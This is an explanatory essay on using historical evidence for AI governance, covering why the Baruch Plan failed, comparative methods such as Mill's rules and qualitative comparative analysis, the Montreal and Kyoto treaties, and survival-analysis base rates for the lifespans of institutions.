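President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch didn't want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no great power could veto. He also made a survey of Soviet resources the first step and returned mining and refining to private industry. A history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office, describes only the punishments as a major change, but Zaidi and Dafoe treat the other two changes as crucial too.

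Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban on atomic weapons. States would destroy their bombs within three months and punish violators under their own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council.

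### Why did it fail?

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Soviet aims: Stalin would have refused any plan that denied him a bomb | A bomb programme that diplomacy did not slow, and private papers that treat the talks as propaganda |
| American terms: a fairer plan would have won Soviet consent | Private Soviet interest in a deal with other stages or with the veto intact |
| Mistrust over inspection: both sides could have accepted a ban, but not the inspections needed to trust it | Private alarm about foreign inspectors, with flexibility on other points |

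The first explanation passes its hoop test. The historian David Holloway notes in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) that Stalin launched a crash atomic bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. But a Soviet leader willing to bargain would probably have started one too, since the United States had just destroyed two cities.

Gromyko's view, forty years later, is better evidence. He was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American ones. Fairfield and Charman advise researchers to treat the fact that a particular person said a particular thing as the evidence, and then to ask how likely he was to say it under each explanation. A Soviet diplomat had every reason to blame American terms, so Gromyko's testimony carries more weight because he did not simply do so. But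 he was speaking after four decades of arms race, which may have shaped his view. Holloway quotes the remark, as do Zaidi and Dafoe, but it is still only one piece of evidence.

The cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, are harder to interpret. Molotov's *Cable No. 198* (1946), sent on 7 November, suggested adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet proposals. Stalin agreed two days later. His *Incoming Cable No. 2030* (1946) said that control of the atomic ban "can and should be constant". On its face, this counts against both Soviet aims and mistrust over inspection as explanations, because Stalin was writing in secret and had no audience to impress.

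But the reasons the two men gave look more like tactics than a change of heart. Molotov raised inspection because American diplomats and newspapers were attacking its absence. Stalin thought it more advantageous to adopt the American text on control, so that the whole could pass as a joint "Russian-American proposal". He also wanted inspection of cuts in conventional arms to end once states had made them, because after that it would be "not to our advantage". When he approved a fuller version later that month, the plan, according to the archive's summary, was not to draw attention to this time limit. The inspectors would also have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Still, the cables are only suggestive evidence of tactics, a "straw in the wind" rather than a "smoking gun".

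There is good evidence that the American terms were lopsided. In its first detailed attack, *Pravda* objected that the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made a similar complaint. He wrote that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Under the plan, it would have to reveal both before the Americans decided whether to continue. Baruch preferred no deal to a weaker one. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Nobody in power was offering fairer terms, though even those might not have been enough to secure an agreement.

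Inspection was also a real problem. American officials badly needed information about the Soviet bomb programme. General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested its first in August 1949. Inspectors with enough access to correct him would also have learned where the Soviet mines and plants were, and several American generals favoured destroying the programme by force. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without Moscow seeing it as a threat to the Soviet Union's existence.

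They conclude that the failure was *overdetermined*, meaning that more than one cause would have been enough by itself. This is probably right, though Soviet aims have the strongest direct support. Overdetermination also complicates the arithmetic, which works only when the explanations exclude one another. A researcher has to add "several causes, each sufficient" as a separate explanation, and few documents help distinguish it from the others. For example, even proof that Stalin would have refused any proposal would not show that Baruch's terms were acceptable.

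Historians still disagree about Baruch's sincerity. Shane Maddock discusses the possibility that Baruch's plan was an "obvious propaganda ploy", while others describe Baruch as weakly committed and protecting American interests. Historians also disagree about whether the exposure of Soviet atomic spies did much to change American policy.

### Rewriting as little as possible

The claim that Baruch's terms caused the plan to fail is counterfactual, because it implies that the plan would have succeeded with other terms. Historians who argue this way usually try to follow a rule of *minimal rewriting*, which means changing as little of the past as possible, choosing a change that could easily have happened, and then working out what follows. The more of the past a writer changes, the less the real evidence constrains the rest of the story.

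Suppose that in March 1946 Truman had sent Acheson to the UN instead of Baruch, a small change given that Truman soon regretted choosing Baruch. The Acheson-Lilienthal version relied more on transparency and cooperation than on punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, so there would have been no quarrel over the veto. But the plan would probably still have failed, because an international body would still have owned Soviet uranium mines, America would still have given up its bombs last, and Stalin's programme would already have been seven months old. Truman had also picked Baruch to satisfy Congress, so Acheson's version might have failed in Washington.

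An earlier change looks more promising. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, proposed a simple covenant with Britain and the Soviet Union. The Soviets would not build a bomb, and the West would share peaceful technology and promise not to use its own bombs. OSTI quotes his warning that without a real partnership there would be "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character". Stimson had given no thought to safeguards. Without inspectors, Stalin would have been more likely to sign the covenant, but he could also have broken it more easily, so the agreement would have been less likely to last.

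The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe place this among their "distant" counterfactuals, alongside military parity between the two powers and leaders who cared far more about the long term. Yet the death of one 66-year-old man is a small change to history. Such a change can still have large consequences, which are hard to trace here because the successors never had to make the decisions in question.

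Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, makes the bolder claim that there might have been no Cold War had Acheson succeeded. This counterfactual breaks the rule because it assumes the success that needs explaining. If the Soviet Union had been ready to let foreigners own its uranium, and the United States ready to surrender its bombs, the two countries would already have overcome most of the hostility behind the Cold War, and the plan might deserve little of the credit for avoiding it.

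### Four objections

People who know an outcome tend to find it inevitable, so hindsight alone could make the failure look "overdetermined." The best check is what people predicted beforehand. *Atomic Power and World Order*, a draft by Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues at Yale (1946), dated four months before Baruch's speech, warned that no control plan could win general acceptance if it required an end to the great-power veto. That was a good forecast, but the people who drafted the Acheson-Lilienthal report were also well informed, and they seem to have sincerely believed that their plan could work. Failure was likely in early 1946, but perhaps not as certain as it looks now.

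A second difficulty is that archives open late and unevenly. The Cold War International History Project's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994) describes how earlier scholars had to rely mainly on American data and on Soviet publications and speeches. Declassified records have since helped a great deal. Without the cables, a historian would know that Molotov publicly proposed inspection but not that he did so in response to the American press. Even so, Zaidi and Dafoe say that the scarcity of work on the Soviet side limited their analysis. If a file is closed or nobody wrote a decision down, failing to find a record is weak evidence that the decision was never made.

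Critics also object that the analyst makes up the probabilities. Fairfield and Charman concede that the numbers are partly arbitrary, but argue that stating them lets other scholars see exactly where they disagree. For example, two analysts might both start with a probability of 0.30 that Stalin was set on refusing every plan, and agree that a Stalin open to a deal would have approved inspection with probability 0.6. The first thinks a Stalin set on refusal would still have approved it as a tactic with probability 0.5, while the second says 0.1. After taking Stalin's approval into account, the first analyst's probability that he was set on refusal falls to 0.26, and the second's falls to 0.07. They can now argue about how often Stalin approved proposals for show, which other documents could help settle.

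Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reports a colleague's remark that researchers were making these judgments anyway. That is a good reason to write the numbers down, but not to trust them to two decimal places. The full calculation is also laborious, so it makes most sense for the few clues on which most of the argument depends.

The last objection, that one case can't show how often such plans fail, has no good reply. Someone who began by treating every success rate as equally likely, and then saw one failure, could be 95% sure only that the success rate lies between about 1% and 84%. Zaidi and Dafoe accept this. They treat the episode as a single observation and look for lessons more in how people formed beliefs and made decisions than in the outcome.

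### What a designer can use

People have long drawn lessons from the Baruch Plan. In the early 1970s, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* drew on its failure for lessons about the next round of arms talks with Moscow. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that AI researchers also draw lessons from the plan. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance, while Emery-Xu and colleagues want to revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. Reviving that idea is more promising if Baruch's terms were the main problem than if Stalin would have rejected any terms.

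Some of the failure points are useful whichever explanation is right. One is the order of disclosure. A state that must reveal its secrets first gets nothing in return if the process stops, so the parties should give up about the same amount at each stage. Another is secrecy inside governments. In January 1946, American military planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Truman believed the American monopoly would last a long time largely because Groves, who controlled the information, told him so, and a government that expects to stay ahead has less reason to bargain.

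The Acheson-Lilienthal report also relied on an unproven technical fix. Its drafters hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, so that it would be hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists attacked the idea soon after the report came out, and it never worked as hoped. An AI inspectorate might similarly depend on an untested method of detecting large training runs, and its designers should ask how much of the agreement would still work if that method failed. Zaidi and Dafoe think verification is easier for nuclear weapons than for AI, so the conflict between reassuring one side and exposing the other may be even harder to resolve for AI.

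## What can a comparison of historical cases show?

Researchers compare several cases to learn how often plans like Baruch's fail and which of their features matter most. Many researchers still reason using two rules that the philosopher John Stuart Mill published in 1843.

Under Mill's *method of agreement*, a researcher collects cases with the same outcome and looks for the one thing they share. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) give the example of four pupils who arrive at the school nurse's office. Their lunches had only coleslaw in common, so the nurse suspects the coleslaw. The *method of difference* requires two cases that have different outcomes and are alike in all respects but one. If twins ate the same lunch, except that only one had coleslaw, and only that twin fell ill, the nurse would again suspect the coleslaw.

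These rules depend on strong assumptions. Lieberson's *Small N's and big conclusions* lists four: a cause always produces its effect, there are no measurement errors, the outcome has only one cause, and causes do not interact. Suppose that coleslaw poisoned two of the pupils and an undercooked hot dog poisoned the other two. No food is common to all four, so the method of agreement wrongly rules out both. Or suppose coleslaw harms only people who take a certain medicine. If neither twin takes it, both stay well, and we would wrongly conclude that coleslaw is harmless to everyone.

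Chance makes comparisons of a few cases just as unreliable. If treaties with trade penalties succeeded 80% of the time and treaties without them 40% of the time, penalties would double the success rate. But a researcher who compared one treaty of each kind would see the treaty with penalties succeed and the other fail only 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6). In 44% of such pairs, both treaties would succeed or both would fail, so penalties would seem to make no difference. In the other 8%, only the treaty without penalties would succeed, so penalties would seem to do harm.

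### Montreal and Kyoto

A well-known comparison in environmental governance is between the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Montreal limited chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, while Kyoto limited greenhouse gases. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports that emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%. Kyoto did far less, and in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett judged that global greenhouse gas emissions would keep rising even if every country joined and complied.

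In both problems, long-lived gases from many countries cause harm that no country can stop alone, and rich countries emitted most of these gases at first. But the treaties and their circumstances differed in at least six ways.

| | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Trade measures | Ban on trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them | None |
| Substitutes | Large producers were developing them and hoped to sell them | Nothing as cheap for most uses of fossil fuels |
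| Producers | Few | Almost every business and household emits |
| Estimates for the United States | Cost $21 billion, benefit $3,575 billion | Cost about $325 billion, benefit smaller |
| Developing countries | Later limits, and money to help meet them | No limits |
| Duration of limits | Permanent | Five years |

These two treaties differ in six ways. Any one or more of those differences could be the explanation, which gives 63 possible explanations ($2^6 - 1$), and the pair fits all of them equally well. A third treaty would rule out some of them, but only if it combined the six features in a new way.

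Experts interpret the ozone and climate cases differently. Sunstein puts most weight on costs and benefits as Americans saw them at the time. Barrett agrees that the ozone problem was easier but thinks the treaty's design, especially its trade ban, "made a huge difference". Magraw (2008) replied that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion.

Evidence from inside the cases can narrow the choice a little. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain $1,352 billion, after costs, by making Montreal's cuts alone. If officials believed anything like that figure, they did not need the threat of a trade ban to persuade them. Developing countries used few CFCs but expected to use more, and as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* (2021) explains, the market open to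 countries outside the treaty shrank with each new member. So American and Indian membership probably had different causes, which violates Lieberson's one-cause assumption within a single treaty.

The causes are also hard to separate. DuPont had about a quarter of the CFC market in the late 1970s and patented a process for making a leading alternative in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. Jehn (2026) writes that the big producers backed a phase-out only after they had found substitutes. Governments may have accepted permanent limits and a trade ban because substitutes had lowered the economic cost of doing so. In that case, using Montreal's rules in a treaty on a harder problem would not reproduce its success. Barrett sees part of this danger, and warns that harsh trade penalties in a climate treaty might not be credible or could start a trade war.

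A better comparison holds either the treaty or the problem fixed. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out versus the delayed methyl bromide phase-out* (2010) holds the treaty fixed. Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, came under the same protocol as CFCs, but its phase-out ran late, so good treaty design was not enough by itself. The review attributes the success with CFCs to the economic opportunities open to their producers.

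Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), powerful greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs in many uses, allow the second kind of comparison. Kyoto covered them but set no limits for China or India. Barrett suggested in 2008 that a separate agreement modelled on Montreal might control such gases better. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol added HFCs to it, and China and India accepted limits. They did so for the same gases under a different treaty, which supports Barrett's view of design. But nineteen years had passed since Kyoto, and substitutes for HFCs had improved.

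### Studying only the successes

A school nurse sees only the sick pupils. If 180 of the school's 200 pupils ate coleslaw that day, there is about a two-thirds chance that any four pupils picked at random all ate it. To judge whether the coleslaw made pupils sick, the nurse also needs to know what the healthy pupils ate.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how often political scientists have made this mistake, which she calls selection on the dependent variable (the outcome that a study sets out to explain). Many scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, where economies had grown fast while governments kept unions weak, and concluded that controlling labour helped growth. Geddes rated developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the ratings with growth between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries,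 repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much larger sample, which included countries that had grown slowly, it accounted for 7%, and countries with more repression tended to grow slightly more slowly.

Specialists largely selected for high growth when they chose the East Asian sample by region, even though growth was not their criterion. East Asian economies grew by an average of 5.2% a year per person, compared with 1.0% in Africa.

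Anyone who studies great treaties to learn how to write one can make the same mistake. The fifty invented treaties below are sorted by whether their members held annual conferences.

| | Annual conferences | No annual conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution fell | 8 | 2 |
| Pollution did not fall | 36 | 4 |
| Success rate | 18% | 33% |

Across all fifty treaties, those with annual conferences did worse than those without. Someone writing a book about only the ten successes would probably recommend annual conferences, because eight of the ten had them.

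Geddes also tested part of Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), which explains the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly by foreign military pressure. In nine Latin American countries with the social structure the theory requires, she counted eight military defeats that involved invasion or loss of territory. Only one of them, Bolivia's, was followed by a revolution within twenty years. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a recent defeat. Geddes concludes that these cases cast doubt on the theory.

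Her count may support Skocpol more than it appears to. In *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), Sekhon argues that once chance plays a part, researchers should compare probabilities, here the probability of revolution with and without a defeat. After a defeat it was 1 in 8. The nine countries also had roughly 65 other twenty-year periods between independence and 1989, with two revolutions, or about 3%. Revolution was therefore about four times as likely after a defeat. But the evidence is thin because there were only three revolutions. If defeat made no difference, at least one of the three would still have followed a defeat about 29% of the time.

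Studies of successes alone are still useful. Geddes thinks they are ideal for working out how an event came about and for finding new ideas. They can also refute a claim that something is *necessary*, because one success without it is enough. In simulations where the true effect was known, Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) found that some rules for choosing cases were far more reliable than others. It is sensible for researchers to pick cases that differ in the suspected cause but are otherwise similar, and to do so before looking at how they turned out.

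### Combinations of causes

Some comparisons involve more cases than a historian can know well but fewer than the hundreds a statistician would like. The sociologist Ragin observes in *The Challenge of Small (and Medium) N Research* that methods for this middle range are underdeveloped. He had proposed *qualitative comparative analysis* (QCA) for it in 1987. Unlike Mill's methods, QCA allows for several causes and for causes that work only in combination.

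The researcher codes each case as having or lacking each condition, then lists every possible combination in a *truth table*. This one describes nine invented treaties.

| Trade penalty | Cheap substitute | Few producers | Treaties | Did pollution fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | 1 | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 | No |
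| No | Yes | No | 1 | No |
| No | No | Yes | 0 | Unknown |
| No | No | No | 2 | No |

The next step is to simplify. The treaties in the top two rows all had a penalty and a substitute, and all succeeded whether producers were few or many. So a penalty with a cheap substitute is *sufficient*: whenever both are present, pollution falls. By the same reasoning, comparing the first and third rows shows that a penalty with few producers is sufficient too. The result is

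penalty AND (cheap substitute OR few producers).

A penalty is also necessary in these data, since no treaty succeeded without one. It is not sufficient, because the treaty in the fourth row had one and failed.

The main criticism of QCA is that its results are fragile. If another expert decided that pollution fell too little under the single treaty in the second row for it to count as a success, the formula would become "penalty AND few producers", and cheap substitutes would drop out of the explanation. The empty row is also a problem, because one successful treaty of that kind would show that penalties are not necessary. Each added condition doubles the number of rows, so ten conditions would need 1,024 rows, nearly all of them empty.

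QCA can also find patterns in outcomes that arose by chance. If coin tosses had decided all nine outcomes, there would be a one-in-four chance that every treaty matched the others in its row, and QCA would then almost always produce a neat formula without exceptions. More elaborate versions allow partial membership, such as 0.7 for "fairly few producers", and tolerate some exceptions, but they require the researcher to choose more cut-offs. In 2015 the political scientists Chris Krogslund, Donghyun Danny Choi and Mathias Poertner showed that small changes in such settings could considerably alter the results of published studies. Defenders answer that researchers should repeat the analysis under other reasonable codings and go back to the cases to check the mechanism. A formula that survives these checks deserves some trust.

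### When the records are missing

Larger databases relieve the shortage of cases but make coding errors harder to see. Researchers working for Seshat, a databank of past societies, consult historians and record hundreds of features of each society, century by century. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues used it in *Nature* to test the idea that belief in "moralizing gods", who punish people for wronging one another, helped societies grow large. They examined 414 societies from 30 regions over some 10,000 years and reported that belief in such gods usually appeared after a society had become large and complex. If so, the belief could not have caused the growth.

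For about three fifths of the entries in the analysis, nobody knew whether people had believed in such gods, and the team had entered these unknowns as "absent". Early and small societies often had no writing, so their beliefs are the most likely to be missing. Coding them as absent made belief in these gods seem to begin late, around the time people began to write things down.

Suppose that, of ten small societies, one is known to have had moralizing gods, one is known to have lacked them, and eight left no evidence. The true share with such gods could be anything from 10% to 90%. Entering the eight unknowns as zeros produces an estimate of 10% and hides the uncertainty.

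Bret Beheim and colleagues found that without this step, the support for the published claim disappeared, and their own analysis supported the opposite conclusion. The original team retracted the article in 2021. In later papers with fuller data, members of the team again found that moralizing gods had not driven the growth of societies. They concluded that warfare and productive farming had encouraged both large societies and moralizing religion. Their conclusion may be right, but the retracted article was never good evidence for it.

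A database of international institutions could go wrong in the same way if researchers coded missing records of abandoned negotiations or secret understandings as "nothing happened".

### Analogy as advice

Policymakers rarely have a truth table, and more often hear in a meeting that the present problem is just like an earlier one. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May recommend that, before using such an analogy, policymakers write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation, then list how it resembles the past case and how it differs.

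One of their examples is the American swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier died at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and scientists linked the virus to the influenza of 1918, which had killed tens of millions of people. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials halted the programme over reports of a rare paralysing illness. The pandemic never came. The new virus did resemble that of 1918, with the important difference that it had not spread beyond the base.

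In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Neustadt and May's test of this comparison might begin like this.

| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| The same technology has civilian and military uses | Anyone who obtains a model can copy it almost for free, but nobody can copy uranium |
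| A few countries are far ahead | Private companies lead in AI, while governments built the first bombs |
| Both need scarce physical inputs: enriched uranium or advanced chips | A bomb needs a roughly fixed amount of material, but better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability |
| Rivals want assurance that others are not cheating | Inspectors can weigh uranium, but no single measurement shows how dangerous a model is |

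A difference between two cases matters if it affects the reason the older institution works. IAEA inspectors, for example, compare a state's declared nuclear material with what they find. Similar accounting might work for large stocks of chips, at least for a time, but it would work poorly for models that are already trained. Counting similarities and differences would be pointless, since anyone can add more of either.

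The most important difference is in which states must accept inspections. The IAEA's compulsory inspections apply to states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, open only the sites they choose to offer. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would inspect every state except the leading AI states, which create most of the risk. An agency that also bound the leading states would be closer to the Baruch Plan, which failed.

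Neustadt and May also recommend asking what new facts would change your mind, a question that Russell Alexander, a public health professor, raised during the swine flu debate. The analogy behind an "IAEA for AI" would become considerably stronger, for example, if engineers demonstrated a reliable way to verify from outside what a data centre is computing.

### California's six cases

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models, and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) bases part of that advice on historical cases. The group looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, using documents from the time and later scholarship.

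The group's first long case is the internet. Its designers built it for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a student's program, meant to count connected machines, spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them. Many weaknesses remained after the internet became commercial, and the group inferred that early design choices are hard to undo. The second case is tobacco. Companies hid what they knew about cancer, and the group concluded that public disclosure and independent checks are needed. The third is the oil industry, whose own researchers forecast global warming while companies publicly stressed uncertainty. The group argued that outside assessment of risks could have led to better policy. Shorter cases on pesticides, building codes and seat belts support the claim that regulation need not stop an industry from thriving.

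Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge limits to these comparisons. They do not assume that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies. They also point out that a driver can reduce personal risk by wearing a seat belt, while nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society.

The inference from the oil case is weaker than it first appears because, according to the report itself, the companies' internal findings matched the projections of independent academics. Governments therefore already had outside evidence, and another assessment might have changed little. Similarly, the link between tobacco and lung cancer was public by the 1950s, but the first federal rule, in 1966, required only a mild warning on the packet. Bommasani and colleagues concede that transparency alone is insufficient.

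The choice of cases also favours government action. The long cases involve weak or late regulation followed by serious harm, while the short ones involve regulation that worked. None of the six covers a government that acted early against a danger that turned out to be small, as with swine flu in 1976, or one that did nothing and no harm followed. The draft received more than 60 comments, and some made a related complaint that the cases described policy successes but not policy failures. The final version said more about incentives and about conflicts between state and federal rules, but its main cases stayed the same.

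In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require independent audits, although the group's main lesson from tobacco and oil was that outsiders need to check companies' claims.

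## What do base rates say about institutions and catastrophes?

The California group picked its six cases by hand. A researcher can instead choose a class of similar cases, count them all, and calculate a *base rate*, which is how often an event has happened among them. This works fairly well for the lifespans of institutions, because hundreds have begun and ended, but badly for the worst catastrophes, which have happened rarely or never.

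### Measuring a lifespan

The standard method for lifespans is *survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Its basic quantity is the *hazard rate*, the chance that something ends in the next period, given that it has not yet done so. The *survival curve* gives the share still alive at each age. If $h_1$ is the hazard in the first year, $h_2$ in the second and so on, the share that lasts $t$ years is

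$$S(t) = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_t).$$

With a steady hazard of 2% a year, for example, the chance of lasting 50 years is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%.

Institutions that still exist make it harder to estimate how long institutions last. Suppose a researcher has records of five organisations. One closed at age 5 and another at age 20, while the other three are still running at ages 10, 30 and 40. The average age at closure is 12.5 years, but that average leaves out the two that have lasted longest. Survival analysis includes each organisation that is still running up to its current age, then drops it from the calculation. Statisticians call these records *censored*. At age 5, one of the five organisations closed, so 4/5 survived. By age 20, the ten-year-old organisation has dropped out, and one of the remaining three closed, so 2/3 of those survived. The estimated chance of lasting beyond 20 years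 is therefore $4/5 \times 2/3$, or 53%.

Raw survival rates often count institutions too new to have reached the age in question. The news site The Local reports that only 14 of the 900 national constitutions ever enacted (1.6%) had reached the age of 100, but many of the 900 had been enacted less than a century earlier.

### Constitutions and international organisations

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, traced the constitutions of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. They found 792, of which 192 were still in force. They estimated that half of all constitutions end within 18 years and only 19% last 50, although they give the second figure as 25% elsewhere in the paper. The average lifespan was about 10 years in Africa, 12 in Latin America and 32 in Western Europe.

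The figure for age 18 is enough for a rough forecast. If half die within 18 years and the hazard never changes, it must be about 3.8% a year, and the chance of lasting 50 years is

$$0.5^{50/18} \approx 0.15.$$

The estimate from the data, 19%, is a little higher because the hazard tends to fall as constitutions age.

International organisations last longer than constitutions. Between 1815 and 2005, states founded 561 organisations with at least three member states and a permanent secretariat. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist. About half of those 218 ended within 20 years of their founding, so roughly 80% of all the organisations lasted at least 20 years, compared with fewer than half of constitutions.

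These figures depend on what counts as a death. The League of Nations dissolved in 1946, but the United Nations took over several of its functions. About 100 of the 218 organisations ended in this way or by merging with another body. If only the others count as dead, the share falls from 39% to about a fifth.

An organisation can also stop achieving anything without closing. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examined 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and classified about 52% as alive, 38% as "zombies" and 10% as dead. The percentages appear to refer to years of organisational life, since an organisation can move between categories. A zombie still holds meetings or keeps an office, but its members trade less with one another than their wealth, distance and common languages would predict. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, stopped meeting in 1994 and did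 not meet in full again until 2012.

Gray's test can misjudge organisations whose members trade little for reasons that no secretariat could change. It also misses success at other tasks. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, did little for trade but became an effective peacekeeper. Still, counting only formal closures makes international organisations look healthier than they are. An AI inspectorate that kept its headquarters but lost access to the leading companies would count as a survivor in most databases.

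Deaths also cluster in time, with 29% of existing international organisations dying in the 1940s, compared with 5% in the 1980s. The 561 organisations are therefore not independent pieces of evidence, since one world war could end many of them at once. A forecast that an inspectorate founded in 2030 will last until 2080 also depends on an assumption about war between great powers, which the inspectorate might exist to help prevent.

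### Choosing the reference class

A *reference class* is the group of past cases from which a researcher takes a base rate. The choice of reference class can affect the estimate more than any later calculation. Here are four estimates of the chance that a new institution lasts 50 years.

| Reference class | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|
| Constitutions that are hard to amend | 13% |
| All national constitutions | 19% |
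| International organisations | About 58% |
| Constitutions that are easy to amend | 70% |

The first, second and fourth figures come from Elkins and colleagues. The third is a rough extrapolation, which assumes that international organisations' average death rate over their first 20 years continues afterwards.

Part of the gap between 13% and 70% comes from how Elkins and colleagues define the death of a constitution, so the gap is weaker evidence for making a new treaty easy to amend than it looks. They count a constitution as dead when people change it without following its own amendment procedure. Where that procedure is easy, a complete rewrite can pass as an amendment and the constitution "survives". South Korea overhauled its constitution in this way for each of its six republics. The definition can't explain the whole gap, because most amendments change little. On 92 features that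 the researchers coded, amended texts correlated with their earlier versions at 0.98, compared with 0.53 for replacements. Differences between the countries that choose each kind of procedure may also explain some of the gap.

An AI inspectorate belongs to several classes of organisation. Technical and scientific organisations have had low death rates, as have organisations with members from all over the world. Security organisations have had the highest, at least when an organisation that was replaced is counted as having survived. Technical organisations might be the better comparison if inspectors mostly measured computing power, but an inspectorate that could block an American or Chinese company's product would look more like a security organisation.

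Comparisons within one database can differ widely. After statistical adjustment for other features, European organisations died at about seven times the rate of global ones. In the raw data, 41% of regional organisations and 28% of global ones had died, a much smaller gap. The sevenfold figure depends heavily on the model, so it would be unwise to apply it to a new organisation.

Some reference classes also can't be used when an institution is founded. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major organisations that have died since 1815, and major organisations have died at a much lower rate than minor ones. But an organisation becomes major partly by surviving and attracting members, so its founders can't know that it will belong to this class. None of these databases includes plans that states never adopted, such as the Baruch Plan, so every figure in the table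 applies only once an institution exists.

### Does the risk fall or rise with age?

Suppose that half of all institutions of some kind end within 18 years. That fact leaves open what happens to the other half. The invented curves below all pass through the same point, but their hazards change differently with age. (They are Weibull curves, a standard family in survival analysis, with shape parameters of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.)

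| Hazard | New institution lasts 50 years | 50-year-old institution lasts 50 more |
|---|---|---|
| Falls with age | 31% | 62% |
| Stays constant | 15% | 15% |
| Rises with age | 4% | 0.3% |

For constitutions and international organisations, the evidence mostly favours the first row, though the hazard may fall more gently. The hazard for international organisations declines after about 30 years. For constitutions, Elkins and colleagues found an overall decline with peaks near ages 10 and 35. A passage from their later book, quoted in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), gives a single peak at age 15. The overall decline is more believable than the exact age of any peak.

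Older institutions may be less likely to end because institutions grow stronger with age, as theories of path dependence suggest, but sorting can produce the same pattern if fragile institutions end sooner. Imagine that half of new treaties are fragile, with a 10% chance of ending each year, and half are sturdy, with a 1% chance. The average hazard starts at 5.5%. After 20 years most of the fragile treaties have ended, and the average hazard among the remaining treaties is about 2.2%, even though no treaty has become safer. A designer therefore can't infer from this decline that a fragile treaty will become safer once it survives its first decade.

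States seem to behave differently. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applies survival analysis to premodern states and finds that the risk of a state ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation, then levelled off. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports that the main sample covered 324 states and that the pattern was similar around the world. According to the website Resilience, a second set of 291 societies, from the Seshat databank, gave similar results.

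Sorting pushes the average hazard down, so it can't explain a rising one, but missing records might. A kingdom that collapsed after 15 years is less likely to appear in an encyclopedia of empires, one of the sources for the main sample, so the early death rate may look too low. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, inequality or growing complexity could make states more vulnerable, but the survival curve doesn't show which of these, if any, is responsible. A modern inspectorate also differs from a state in having no harvests or provinces to lose, so the records of international organisations are a better guide to its first 50 years than those of ancient kingdoms.

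### When nothing has happened yet

Counting deaths is no help when the event of interest has never occurred. A researcher can still ask what a yearly risk would mean over a long period. If the risk is $f$ each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one event in $T$ years is

$$1-(1-f)^T.$$

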